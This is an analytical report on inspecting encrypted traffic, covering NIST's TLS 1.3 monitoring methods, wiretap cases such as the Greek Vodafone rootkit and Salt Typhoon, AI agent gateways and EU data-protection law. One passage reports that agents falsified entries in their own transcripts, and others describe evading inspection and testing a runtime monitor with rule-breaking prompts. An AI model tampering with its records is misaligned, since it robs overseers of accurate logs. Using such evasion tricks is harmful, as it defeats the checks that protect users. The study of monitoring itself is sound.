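The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to show that a company can adopt TLS 1.3 and still monitor its servers. The final guide, SP 1800-37, by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), appeared in September 2025. Its authors include staff of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, and Russ Housley, who had co-written both of the failed proposals to the IETF. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes three methods that the project built in a laboratory:

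| Method | How the monitor gets the plain text | What a thief gains from one stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-lifetime keys | The server reuses one Diffie-Hellman key pair for a set period, and the monitor has a copy | Every connection to that server in that period |
| Exported session keys | A program on the server copies the key of each new connection and sends it to the monitor | One connection |
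| Break and inspect | A device between client and server ends one TLS connection and starts another | With a server's private key, the ability to impersonate that server |

Bounded-lifetime keys are the static keys of 2017 with an expiry date. The choice between them and exported session keys is largely about how many keys the company must look after and how many connections each key can decrypt. If a server accepts 1,000 connections a second and changes its key pair every hour, the company has 24 pairs a day to look after, and each can decrypt 3.6 million connections. If the server exports session keys instead, each key can decrypt only one connection, but the company has 86.4 million of them a day to look after.

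The third method resembles the inspection of employees' web traffic, except that the device does not need to forge certificates. The company owns the servers, so it loads their real certificates and private keys into the device.

All three methods also let a company read traffic later, if it stores the encrypted recording and the keys. NIST stores the keys in a separate system, encrypted under a master key that a hardware module protects. With bounded-lifetime keys, an analyst's software sends that system details of one recorded handshake and gets back the keys for that session only. The people who hold the recordings therefore never hold the server's key, and the system can log each request.

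NIST notes that exporting session keys maintains forward secrecy, so a thief who steals only the server's long-term key can't read recorded sessions. But a thief who takes both the recordings and the store of exported keys can read every session whose keys are still there. The protection therefore depends on how soon the company deletes the keys, which no protocol can control.

NIST's *Now Available* (2025) limits the guide to application servers in data centres that an organisation controls. This limit answers much of the earlier objection, since nobody is asking browsers or public websites to accept weaker encryption. However, the guide doesn't help with traffic to servers that someone else runs.

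### Exemptions for banks and hospitals

Companies that inspect employees' web traffic commonly exempt banking and health sites, partly out of decency and partly to avoid liability. European employers also have data-protection duties to consider.

The opening message of a TLS handshake normally contains the website's name in readable form. The proxy looks up that name in a list of sites sorted by category. If the category is exempt from inspection, the proxy passes the encrypted connection through untouched, and the browser receives and checks the site's real certificate. This restores the privacy and security that the employee loses under inspection.

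The exemption depends on a website's address, though, so it doesn't cover confidential information that people share elsewhere. An employee who reads test results on a hospital's website is protected, but if the same employee types the symptoms into a search engine or emails a sister about them, the proxy inspects what they wrote. The rule works tolerably because a website usually has one main subject, so its name is a fair guide to what people do there.

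### What carries over to agents

A gateway gives a company the same plain text as an inspection proxy but needs no forged certificate, because the agents connect to it by design. It still has to check the provider's certificate as carefully as a browser would. The percentages from 2016 don't apply to gateways, which are different products, but the NSA's warning about concentration does. The law firm's gateway handles the confidences of every client whose case a lawyer's agent has worked on, and it may also hold the firm's credentials for its provider.

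A gateway can inspect only the traffic of agents configured to use it. If a lawyer installs a new agent without asking, that agent connects straight to its provider, and only an inspection proxy on the firm's network could read the exchange. A firm that wants to cover both kinds of agent needs both a gateway and a proxy. It will then decrypt the approved agents' traffic twice, which the NSA advises against, unless it sets the proxy to exempt the gateway's connections.

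Pinning matters more for agents than for browsers. An agent's developer can make it accept only the provider's real key, with no exception for certificates that an administrator has installed. Such an agent will reject the forged certificate and stop working. The firm can then let the agent's traffic through unread or ban the agent. A frustrated employee may instead switch off the agent's certificate checks, which would leave it open to any impostor.

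A company cannot inspect the connections that other companies' agents make. When the law firm's translation agent sends the Portuguese passage to its own model provider, the connection starts in a network where the firm has no root certificate or gateway. The same is true of a web search that the provider runs on its own servers during a task. NIST's key-sharing methods do not work even on the firm's own connection to its provider, because they require control of the server. They would suit a deployer that runs a model in its own data centre.

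The objections to logging at the endpoint apply differently to agents. Banks complained that programmers cannot foresee what to record, but an agent's runtime already handles the complete list of messages and can save it, which makes the EFF's advice to log at the endpoint easier to follow. The complaint about tampering has grown stronger, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. A gateway's record is harder for an agent to alter, and because the runtime resends earlier messages with each request, the gateway may hold an older copy that reveals the change.

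Exemptions by category carry over least well to agents, because everything an agent sends to its model goes to one address, whatever the subject. The law firm's third request, for example, mixed the medical letter with other clients' cases. The firm can avoid reading the letter only by exempting its AI provider, which would leave all the agent's requests to the model uninspected.

Exempting websites from inspection doesn't keep what an agent reads there confidential. Suppose an agent logs in to a hospital's website to get an employee's test results, and the proxy doesn't decrypt that connection. The agent still sends the results to the model with every later request, and the inspector can read them there, even though the firm's policy is never to inspect health sites.

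The firm could try to sort prompts by subject instead of by address. But software has to read a prompt to tell that it is medical, so the exemption can apply only after that first reading. That may be acceptable if the software runs on the employee's device or checks the text without revealing it to anyone. It still differs from the earlier exemption, under which the proxy never decrypted the page.

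A label attached at the source would avoid that reading. The runtime can identify which tool fetched the test results, and could mark the whole task as exempt from then on. This would protect the employee, but one medical page would switch off inspection for the rest of the task, including for any stolen password. An attacker who learned of the rule could evade inspection by making the agent open a hospital's website first.

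## What did lawful interception show about building in access?

The banks in the TLS dispute wanted to read traffic on their own networks, but police and intelligence agencies want to read other people's traffic and have long asked communications companies to build in a way to do it. This arrangement is usually called lawful interception, and US law has required phone companies to provide it since 1994.

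### From court order to copied call

Digital networks made it harder to tap a phone by attaching a wire to a line, so the FBI asked for a law, and Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) summarises the Act in *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Carriers must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, supply details such as the number dialled, and deliver both to the government. They must do this unobtrusively and protect any communications that the interception order doesn't cover. In 2005 the FCC extended these duties to broadband companies and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary network.

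Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, describe how a tap works on a common type of Ericsson switch, the computer that connects calls:

1. An investigator gets a court order and presents it to the phone company.
2. An employee enters the target's number in a management program. CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take part, so US police cannot switch on a tap by themselves.
3. The program passes the request to the switch. Whenever the target makes or receives a call, the switch copies the conversation into a second stream.
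4. The switch sends the copy to a phone line that investigators use, and the callers notice nothing.

The management program keeps a list of requests, and the switch keeps a list of active taps. An auditor who compares the two can find a tap that nobody requested.

On a broadband line, the carrier copies data instead of a call. If the subscriber's app has encrypted the data, the carrier can hand over only the encrypted version. This is why governments have also wanted access to encryption keys.

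### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government argued that widespread encryption would be disastrous for law enforcement. It proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for the government to decrypt what users sent. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, a trusted third party would hold copies of the keys and hand them over on proper legal authority.

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes an often proposed version of key escrow. The sender's device encrypts a message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key twice, once for the recipient and once for the escrow agent. Both encrypted copies of the key travel with the message. If the police record the message and get a warrant, the escrow agent decrypts its copy of the key, and the police can read the text.

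Most of the fifteen people who wrote the article had studied key escrow in 1997. They found that giving police quick access requires keeping extremely sensitive secret keys available at all times. A dishonest employee or a successful attack could expose everything those keys protect. Every publicly proposed scheme they knew of had major flaws, and a universal one would have needed a huge number of agencies, companies and key holders to work together securely.

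The government dropped the Clipper chip, and the wider push for escrow ended in 2000. Abelson and colleagues credit pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies. Since nobody deployed key escrow widely, its history is poor evidence of how often thieves would have obtained the keys. It is better evidence of whether the fears behind the proposal were justified. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. That did not happen, and by 2015 the police had better means of surveillance than in 1992.

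### The tapping of the Greek government

Vodafone Greece had not bought Ericsson's interception option. Activating it would have cost millions of dollars, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). But a software upgrade to the company's switches in early 2003 still installed the part that copies calls, without the management program and its list of interception requests.

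In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software on three of the switches. The software altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code on a switch so that the intruders could start taps directly, and it kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory. The switches then sent copies of calls to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, several activists and an employee of the US embassy.

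The software also hid from the company's engineers, apparently by leaving its own activity out of the list of running programs. If an intruder typed six spaces after an ordinary command, the switch stopped logging and accepted interception commands.

The taps ran for about seven months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson's investigators searched the switch's regular copies of its memory, found the tapped numbers, and alerted Vodafone on 4 March. Four days later the chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before anyone traced them.

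Other evidence disappeared too. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. In July 2005 an upgrade wiped the access logs on two of the three servers that engineers used to reach the switches' management system. Vodafone also destroyed one site's visitors' books during the investigation, following its usual schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. A decade after the taps, Abelson and colleagues still described the culprits as unknown.

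Spinellis (2007), in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, reports that the computer scientist Matt Blaze saw the case as evidence that interception interfaces invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed, but stressed logging and procedure. The details support both views. The intruders didn't have to write the code that copies calls, because Ericsson had already supplied it. Vodafone had never bought the management program, so it had no list of requests to compare with the taps. An unused interception system may therefore have been more dangerous than one in regular use, although an auditor might also have missed software this sophisticated.

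### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had penetrated the US carriers AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, had possibly spent months inside systems for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. Critics of built-in access took the hack as confirmation of their view. The EFF wrote that the hackers had apparently used the path that carriers had set up for law enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, stated without qualification that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required (EPIC, 2025).

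Officials have confirmed less than that. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests. The agencies did not say in that announcement whether the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to anyone.

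In December, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had got into the wiretap systems but had not necessarily first entered the networks through them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. The official would not say which foreign-intelligence surveillance systems they had reached. Cybersecurity Dive reported from the same briefing that most of the stolen records showed where, when and with whom customers had communicated, but contained no audio or text.

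According to the best-known figures, which come from the press, the Salt Typhoon campaign affected around 80 companies in the US and abroad, and the hackers accessed the communications of about 150 people. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers breached at least nine US carriers, including the wiretap systems of several.

The public evidence therefore doesn't fully support EPIC's account. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, so these records, the hackers' largest haul, would have existed even without CALEA. The Act added a valuable system for the hackers to reach once they were inside. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretaps to work out which of its agents the FBI has identified, and warn them. According to Abelson and colleagues, Chinese hackers had already broken into Google's database of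 surveillance targets, presumably for the same reason.

The US government had also received a warning about the networks themselves. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. One weakness was in SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance, though not to break in.

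### Should carriers have to secure the whole network?

Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that an interception on their switching premises can start only with legal authority and an employee's action. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that the section also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It reasoned that an attacker could enter through an office computer or a supplier and work towards the interception system from there. The FCC added that carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords.

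Under new leadership, the FCC rescinded the ruling in November 2025. The majority argued that section 105 covers only live interception on the switching premises, not stored data or the rest of the network. It also found the ruling vague, and unenforceable until the FCC had made formal rules. It preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary commitments, such as fixing known flaws faster. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, saying "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers who work for a state.

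The majority may have read the words of the Act correctly, but under its reading the duty covers only the switching premises. In the two cases that the FBI official described, the hackers reached the wiretap systems from elsewhere in the network, where that duty would not apply.

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create voluntary security practices and an optional certificate for carriers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Senator Ron Wyden told Bloomberg, which first published Gallagher's story, that Congress could have imposed mandatory standards in time to prevent the hacks if CISA had published the 2022 report. He may be right, but Congress has known about the hacks since 2024, and the Warner–Cruz bill would still impose no requirements on carriers.

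### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron had called for guaranteed access to encrypted communications. They argued that any system providing such access creates a target, because somebody has to hold the credentials that unlock everyone's data. Engineers would normally keep such credentials offline or split them among several holders, but the police want access too quickly for that. The further back the police need to search, the more a thief can take, so a system that lets them search a year of messages puts that whole year at risk. Key escrow would undo forward secrecy, which exists to prevent this kind of loss.

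The article's other main argument is that building in access makes software more complex. Every new feature can interact with existing ones and create a flaw, and an access feature is especially hard to test because users are not supposed to notice it. CALEA applies to a limited number of carriers with similar equipment, but a general rule would have to work for hundreds of thousands of software developers and for the police of many countries. It would have to settle, for instance, whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China must give the Chinese police access.

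Abelson and colleagues cite the Greek case and one in Italy, where insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the tapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, probably for money. They also report that the NSA examined phone switches built to comply with wiretapping mandates and found security problems in every one submitted.

The Greek and Italian cases became known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the interception systems that have run for years without a breach. These cases prove that people abuse built-in access, but they don't show how often. The NSA's result is stronger evidence because the agency tested whatever manufacturers sent in, rather than starting from a scandal.

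### Investigations that fail without access

Comey answered such criticism by saying that the FBI wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear legal rules, and that companies could make access safer by designing it in from the start. Cameron thought a country should not allow a means of communication that the state cannot read even in an extreme case, with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

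This argument is serious because if a court has approved a search for good reasons and the police still cannot read the messages, a victim may go without justice or an attack may go ahead. Abelson and colleagues accept lawful surveillance and acknowledge the case for giving the police the best possible tools. The FBI's failed 1992 forecast suggests that investigators find other methods, but it doesn't prove that they always do.

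However, neither Comey nor Cameron offered a technical design that engineers could examine, and the claim that access can be safe depends on one. Governments also need secure networks themselves. EPIC reports that after Salt Typhoon the FBI recommended that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, which the FBI itself cannot read in transit.

Some experts take a position in between. John Ackerly, a former White House technology official, wanted to keep wiretaps but set strict security standards for them. A working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, concluded in 2019 that access to data stored on phones deserved further discussion, but that access to communications in transit would create a "massive target". Tuccille (2024), in *Chinese Hackers Used U.S. Government-Mandated Wiretap Systems*, quotes the group as evidence against backdoors, though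 the group did not rule out access to stored data. On the evidence so far, taps that are limited to named targets and subject to enforceable security rules are easier to defend than a general duty to keep spare keys.

### Is an AI provider like a phone company?

One major objection to built-in access largely does not apply to agents, because the provider already handles each request in plain text. It can inspect the traffic without escrowed keys and without giving up forward secrecy on the network. It also needs less secrecy than a wiretap, which fails if the target learns about it. The provider can tell customers that it inspects their traffic and let outsiders test the system. The objection would apply again if a provider offered a service whose traffic it could not read and a government ordered it to maintain access.

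If an AI provider has stored a suspect's prompts, investigators can seek an order for them without any new technology. They can't get the prompts this way if the provider stores nothing or the suspect runs a model on private hardware. Governments may therefore press AI companies to keep more data, whereas they once pressed other companies to weaken encryption.

Direct access to plain text still creates a target for attackers, and Abelson and colleagues point out that their analysis also applies to it. In one respect, a provider's store is a bigger target than a wiretap system, because a store kept for 30 days contains the traffic of people nobody suspected. A tap starts after a court order and follows a named person, although it also records everyone that person talks to.

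Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, and an intruder can copy everything within reach. A wiretap system, by comparison, might cover only 100 of the provider's customers, each with 20 exchanges a day. The table shows how many exchanges the intruder gets if the provider notices after one day or after 210 days, roughly as long as the Greek taps lasted. All the figures except the 210 days are invented.

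| What the intruder can reach | Noticed after 1 day | Noticed after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on 100 customers | 2,000 | 420,000 |
| All live traffic, with no store | 1 million | 210 million |
| All live traffic and a 30-day store | 31 million | 240 million |

The store makes a quick theft 31 times as large but a slow one only a seventh larger. Short retention therefore protects customers mainly when the company detects intruders quickly. The first row is also optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the intruder can use only existing taps. In Greece there were no existing taps, and the intruders chose their own targets.

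Private inspection also has no judge to approve it. For a wiretap, an investigator has to persuade a court, and then an employee of a different organisation has to start the interception. When a provider inspects traffic, the same company writes the rules, runs the detector and decides which conversations its staff will open. The customer has agreed to this in a contract, but the witness in the law firm's case has not.

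There are reasons to demand less of a company than of the police. It is protecting its own service, and the worst it can usually do to a customer is close the account. Those reasons are weaker if the company passes what it finds to the police, because a customer could then face a criminal investigation that began with a search no court had approved.

### What providers and deployers can take from the wiretap cases

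The Greek investigators lacked records of who had used the switches. Vodafone could have kept these access logs for years without storing any more phone conversations. An AI provider can likewise delete prompts quickly while keeping a long-term record of which employees and programs opened them. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder who controls the main system cannot alter the evidence.

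The two lists in Ericsson's design would suit AI companies too. One would record every approved reading of a customer's traffic, and the other every reading that took place. Someone outside the team that does the reading could compare them regularly. The comparison would not replace a judge, but it would expose an employee who opened conversations without approval.

Deployers should be wary of inspection features even when they are switched off. If the law firm has turned off content recording on its gateway, an intruder with an administrator's password can turn it on. The firm should therefore check that recording is still off, even if it never intends to use it, or choose a gateway that cannot record content. Salt Typhoon's route through the carriers' networks is a reason to protect the ordinary office computers that administrators use to reach the gateway.

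A provider's closest equivalent to a list of wiretaps is its list of flagged accounts. An attacker who obtained it would know which accounts to abandon and could study the unflagged ones to learn what the detector misses.

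## What does European law allow?

An AI provider in the European Union doesn't need a judge's permission to read its customers' traffic, but it must justify the reading under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it and scanning it with software. The rights it gives people don't depend on a contract, so the witness in the law firm's case has them even against companies she has never dealt with.

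In February 2026 Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, became the first in Europe to publish detailed guidance on agents, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) says that a log can show who used personal data and deter abuse, but can also become "hyper-surveillance" if it records more about users than security requires. The GDPR has no separate rules for agent logs, so whether a log is lawful depends on what it contains, who keeps it, why and for how long.

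### When a provider becomes a controller

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the law firm's agent sends the medical letter to be summarised, the firm is the controller and the AI provider is its processor. Under the AEPD's approach, the translation company would be a processor too, because it receives the text as part of the firm's task.

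Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing counts as the controller for that processing. This can apply to a provider that reads an agent's communications for its own purposes. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives security and model retraining as examples of purposes that an outside service may add. It accepts that these can be lawful, but expects the customer to check the contract for them and consider whether another service would be more suitable.

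Security checks may protect the customer, as when a provider watches for a thief using the customer's account, or protect other people from the customer, as when it checks whether the customer is preparing a cyberattack. The customer could instruct the provider to carry out the first kind. One practical test is whether the provider would stop checking if the customer told it to. If the checks are a condition of using the model, the provider has decided on them itself and is probably the controller, whatever the contract calls it.

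A provider could reply that the GDPR also requires processors to keep data secure, so misuse checks are part of a processor's job. This argument works for attacks on the provider's own systems but is much less convincing for a customer's attacks on strangers.

As a controller, the provider owes duties directly to the witness. It needs its own legal basis for reading the letter, and it must deal with any request from her to see the data or have it deleted. The firm must also justify handing over the letter for this additional purpose.

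### Which legal basis fits inspection?

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. The witness hasn't consented and has no contract with the provider. A company can rely on a legal obligation only if a law imposes one.

The general duty to keep data secure probably doesn't oblige companies to inspect AI agents' communications. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, has advised employers that decrypt and filter their staff's web traffic. Its *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) concludes that the security duty shouldn't by itself create a legal obligation to install a filtering proxy. The same reasoning would apply to the EU AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks but not to read their customers' prompts.

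The security duty still helps the company's case. A controller must report many personal-data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about them, which is hard to do without records. This makes monitoring a reasonable aim, but the company must also show that its particular method is justified.

That leaves legitimate interest, the basis that the CNIL suggests for proxies and the AEPD accepts for necessary and proportionate cybersecurity. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, sets out the test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company must meet all three conditions:

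1. The company, or a third party, has a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

The EDPB has also accepted that legitimate interest may cover online platforms that search for illegal content on their own initiative, as it notes in its report on a public consultation (EDPB, 2026). This closely resembles an AI provider's safety inspection, because in both cases a company looks for wrongdoing by its own users. However, much of what platforms check was posted for others to see, whereas the medical letter was never meant for an audience.

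### The test applied to the medical letter

Suppose the provider scans all requests for signs of a cyberattack, keeps them for 30 days, and lets employees open those the software flags. Preventing break-ins is a legitimate interest, and the test allows the provider to count the interests of potential victims.

Scanning, storage and human reading must each be necessary in their own right. Some attacks leave no trace in the metadata, so scanning the text is probably necessary. Storing the full text for 30 days is necessary only if short labels would miss attacks that the full text reveals. The provider has to demonstrate this, because the GDPR requires controllers to prove that they comply. An employee should open a request only if another automated check can't settle the matter.

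The balance depends partly on what the witness could reasonably expect. She might expect lawyers to read her letter, but she probably wouldn't expect an AI company to keep it in case one of the lawyers turned out to be a hacker. Her diagnosis is also among the most sensitive kinds of information. It helps the provider that it isn't looking for facts about her, that the scan has no consequences for her, and that probably no employee will ever see the letter. Strict access rules and early deletion would also help.

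The AEPD's guide separates effects that are certain from risks that may never materialise. A leak is a risk, but recording a witness's communications affects the witness's rights even if nothing leaks, so a provider can't make the log harmless just by protecting it well.

On these facts, the scan would probably pass the test, and so would human reading if it was rare and tightly controlled. Storing everyone's full text for 30 days is less likely to pass. To defend it, the provider would need evidence of attacks that it could not have found by storing less text or keeping it for less time.

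### The separate rule for health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data and several other special categories of data unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, so passing the legitimate-interest test isn't enough to justify inspecting a medical letter.

The law firm can use the exception for legal claims, which probably covers the summary and the translation, including the provider's work as the firm's processor. The exception doesn't comfortably cover the provider's own search for hackers, because that search has nothing to do with the client's injury. The provider can't rely on explicit consent either, because the witness hasn't given it, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a specific basis in EU or national law.

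The provider also can't avoid the ban by arguing that most of the request isn't medical. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that when a company collects data as a block and can't separate the sensitive items, the ban applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The firm's third request, which mixed the letter with extracts from other clients' cases, looks very much like such a set.

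The provider's best argument comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), a case about search engines. The Court accepted that a search engine must respect Article 9 only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, since it can't check every page before indexing it. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping apply this reasoning to AI developers that collect sensitive data by accident. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, such collection isn't automatically unlawful, but the developer needs concrete safeguards before, during and after training. The EDPB also stressed in its announcement, republished by Europrivacy, that there is no general exemption from Article 9.

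An AI provider's position under Article 9 is weak unless it makes a serious effort to keep letters like the witness's out of its safety logs, for example by deleting health data that its software recognises. The provider could argue that, like a search engine, it receives health data without seeking it. But the search-engine case and the guidelines concern material already on the public web, and the witness's letter was confidential.

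The firm could replace the witness's name with a code before sending the letter. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data with the names replaced isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The method would fail if the letter described an unusual accident that had been in the news.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this part of the law. Its draft would add an exception for special-category data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. The EDPB and the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor supported simpler rules but raised "key concerns" about the wider proposal, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026).

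### Who tells the witness?

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the person the data are about. The controller must normally tell that person within a month who it is, why it has the data and how long it will keep them, among other things.

The law firm may be exempt from Article 14's duty to notify people, because the duty doesn't apply to information that must stay confidential under a legal duty of professional secrecy. The provider isn't bound by a lawyer's duty, but Article 14 also makes an exception where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To notify everyone mentioned in its customers' prompts, the provider would have to search the prompts for names and then find addresses, which would intrude on people's privacy far more than the original scan. A company that relies on this exception must protect people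 in other ways, including by publishing the information the notice would have contained.

In practice, the witness's only notice is a web page that she has no reason to visit. She has a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, but she can't use it if she doesn't know about the processing. She is therefore unlikely to defend her own interests, which is a reason to give them more weight in the balancing test.

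Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages. The regulator considers this incompatible with the GDPR and secured commitments that they would not do it. The statement doesn't address security logs, and training is harder to justify than logging because it serves the company's products rather than the victims of attacks. But the people the regulator was worried about are in the same position as the witness.

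### How much to record, and for how long

Data minimisation, one of the GDPR's basic principles, limits a controller to the data it needs for its purpose. For agents, the AEPD is particularly concerned about the language model, because one model may serve many unrelated tasks and its log can bring together information about the same person from all of them. The AEPD recommends a "no log" or zero-data-retention policy for the model. Under this policy, the model's log would show where a request came from and its type. The controller could still record the content in separate logs for each activity, under its own rules.

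This advice suits the law firm, which could keep the injury case apart from its payroll. It conflicts with what a provider needs to look for attacks across conversations, because the provider would search the log that the AEPD wants emptied. The AEPD wrote its guide for organisations that use agents, and didn't weigh the benefit of such searches to people whom a customer might attack.

Software can enforce some of these limits. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, describe C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls and messages against a policy. The policy lists the types of data that each purpose needs. For minimisation, C-Trace compares everything in a tool call with the lists for that call's purposes:

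data in the call ⊆ data needed for at least one of its purposes

If the firm's policy allowed translations but not names, C-Trace could remove the witness's name or block the call. It also checks for consent, undeclared purposes and the disclosure of data after a deletion request. Kahani and colleagues tested it with prompts designed to make agents break these rules. No attack succeeded when the component that recognises types of data worked perfectly. When they added 10% errors to that component, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded, and the false-alarm rate was at most 16%.

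C-Trace can't determine whether a purpose is lawful, so the policy's author has to specify which purposes rest on legitimate interest. It also creates a new audit log of every event, even those it blocked, so the witness's name could remain there after C-Trace had stopped it from reaching the translation company.

The GDPR lets a controller keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, without setting a number of days. A provider should therefore be able to explain why it chose, for example, 30 days over ten. To find out how long it needs to keep records, it could note the age of the oldest record its investigators needed for each confirmed attack. If they almost never needed anything older than ten days, keeping records for 30 would be hard to defend.

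A controller must also complete a written data-protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The CNIL advises employers to carry one out if their proxy meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them. By this standard, the law firm should assess its gateway before using it to record any content.

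### When an employer reads the traffic

A deployer that inspects its agents' traffic also monitors its employees. The leading European case on monitoring messages at work is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was an engineer in charge of sales at a private company, which asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then asked him about the account, and he said he had used it only for work. The company showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him.

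The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but in 2017 the European Court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that they had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judgment gives national courts six factors to consider, which also work well as a checklist for an agent gateway:

| Factor | What happened to Bărbulescu | What the law firm could do |
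|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | He knew about the ban, but apparently not that the company could read his messages | Tell lawyers before recording starts, and say whether anyone can read the content |
| Extent of monitoring | The company recorded all his messages in real time | Keep metadata, and store content only after an alert |
| Reasons | The Romanian courts identified no specific reason for the monitoring | Name an actual threat, such as leaked passwords |
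| Less intrusive methods | The courts didn't properly examine whether any existed | Have software check the traffic before a person does |
| Consequences | He lost his job | Ban the use of security logs to judge performance |
| Safeguards | The company read the messages before he knew it could | Require a second person's approval to open content |

The Court added that employers need a stronger justification for reading the content of messages than for monitoring their flow. It didn't forbid reading them, and a firm that gave clear notice and had a specific reason might satisfy all six factors.

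The six factors in Bărbulescu concern the employee, so an analysis based on them can easily miss third parties such as his brother and fiancée, who had written some of the messages. Notifying the law firm's staff would likewise not protect the witness, so the firm has to consider her separately under the GDPR.

The CNIL's non-binding advice on proxies is more practical. The CNIL recommends that employers exempt low-risk banking, health and government sites from decryption, and keep the content of decrypted requests only if the proxy finds something malicious. Employers can normally keep access logs for six months to a year, and need to justify anything longer. They should tell employees which kinds of sites are exempt and whether the proxy also covers work from home.

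The same approach could work for a gateway, with metadata kept for months and content deleted at once unless it triggers an alert. But the CNIL's advice excludes tools that look for leaking data and the analysis of outgoing traffic. Much of an agent gateway's work is checking what the agent sends out, so an employer can't assume the CNIL would approve the gateway on the same terms.

### Confidential communications

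The GDPR protects information about people, while the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects communications even if they contain no personal secrets. Article 5(1) of the directive requires member states to ban intercepting or storing messages on public networks, or the related metadata, without the consent of the users concerned. It makes exceptions for legally authorised interception and for the storage needed to deliver a message, but not for a company's legitimate interest.

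The ePrivacy Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which differ in detail. Its confidentiality rules cover phone and internet companies and, since December 2020, webmail and messaging apps. The rules are strict enough that in 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exception for messaging services that voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material.

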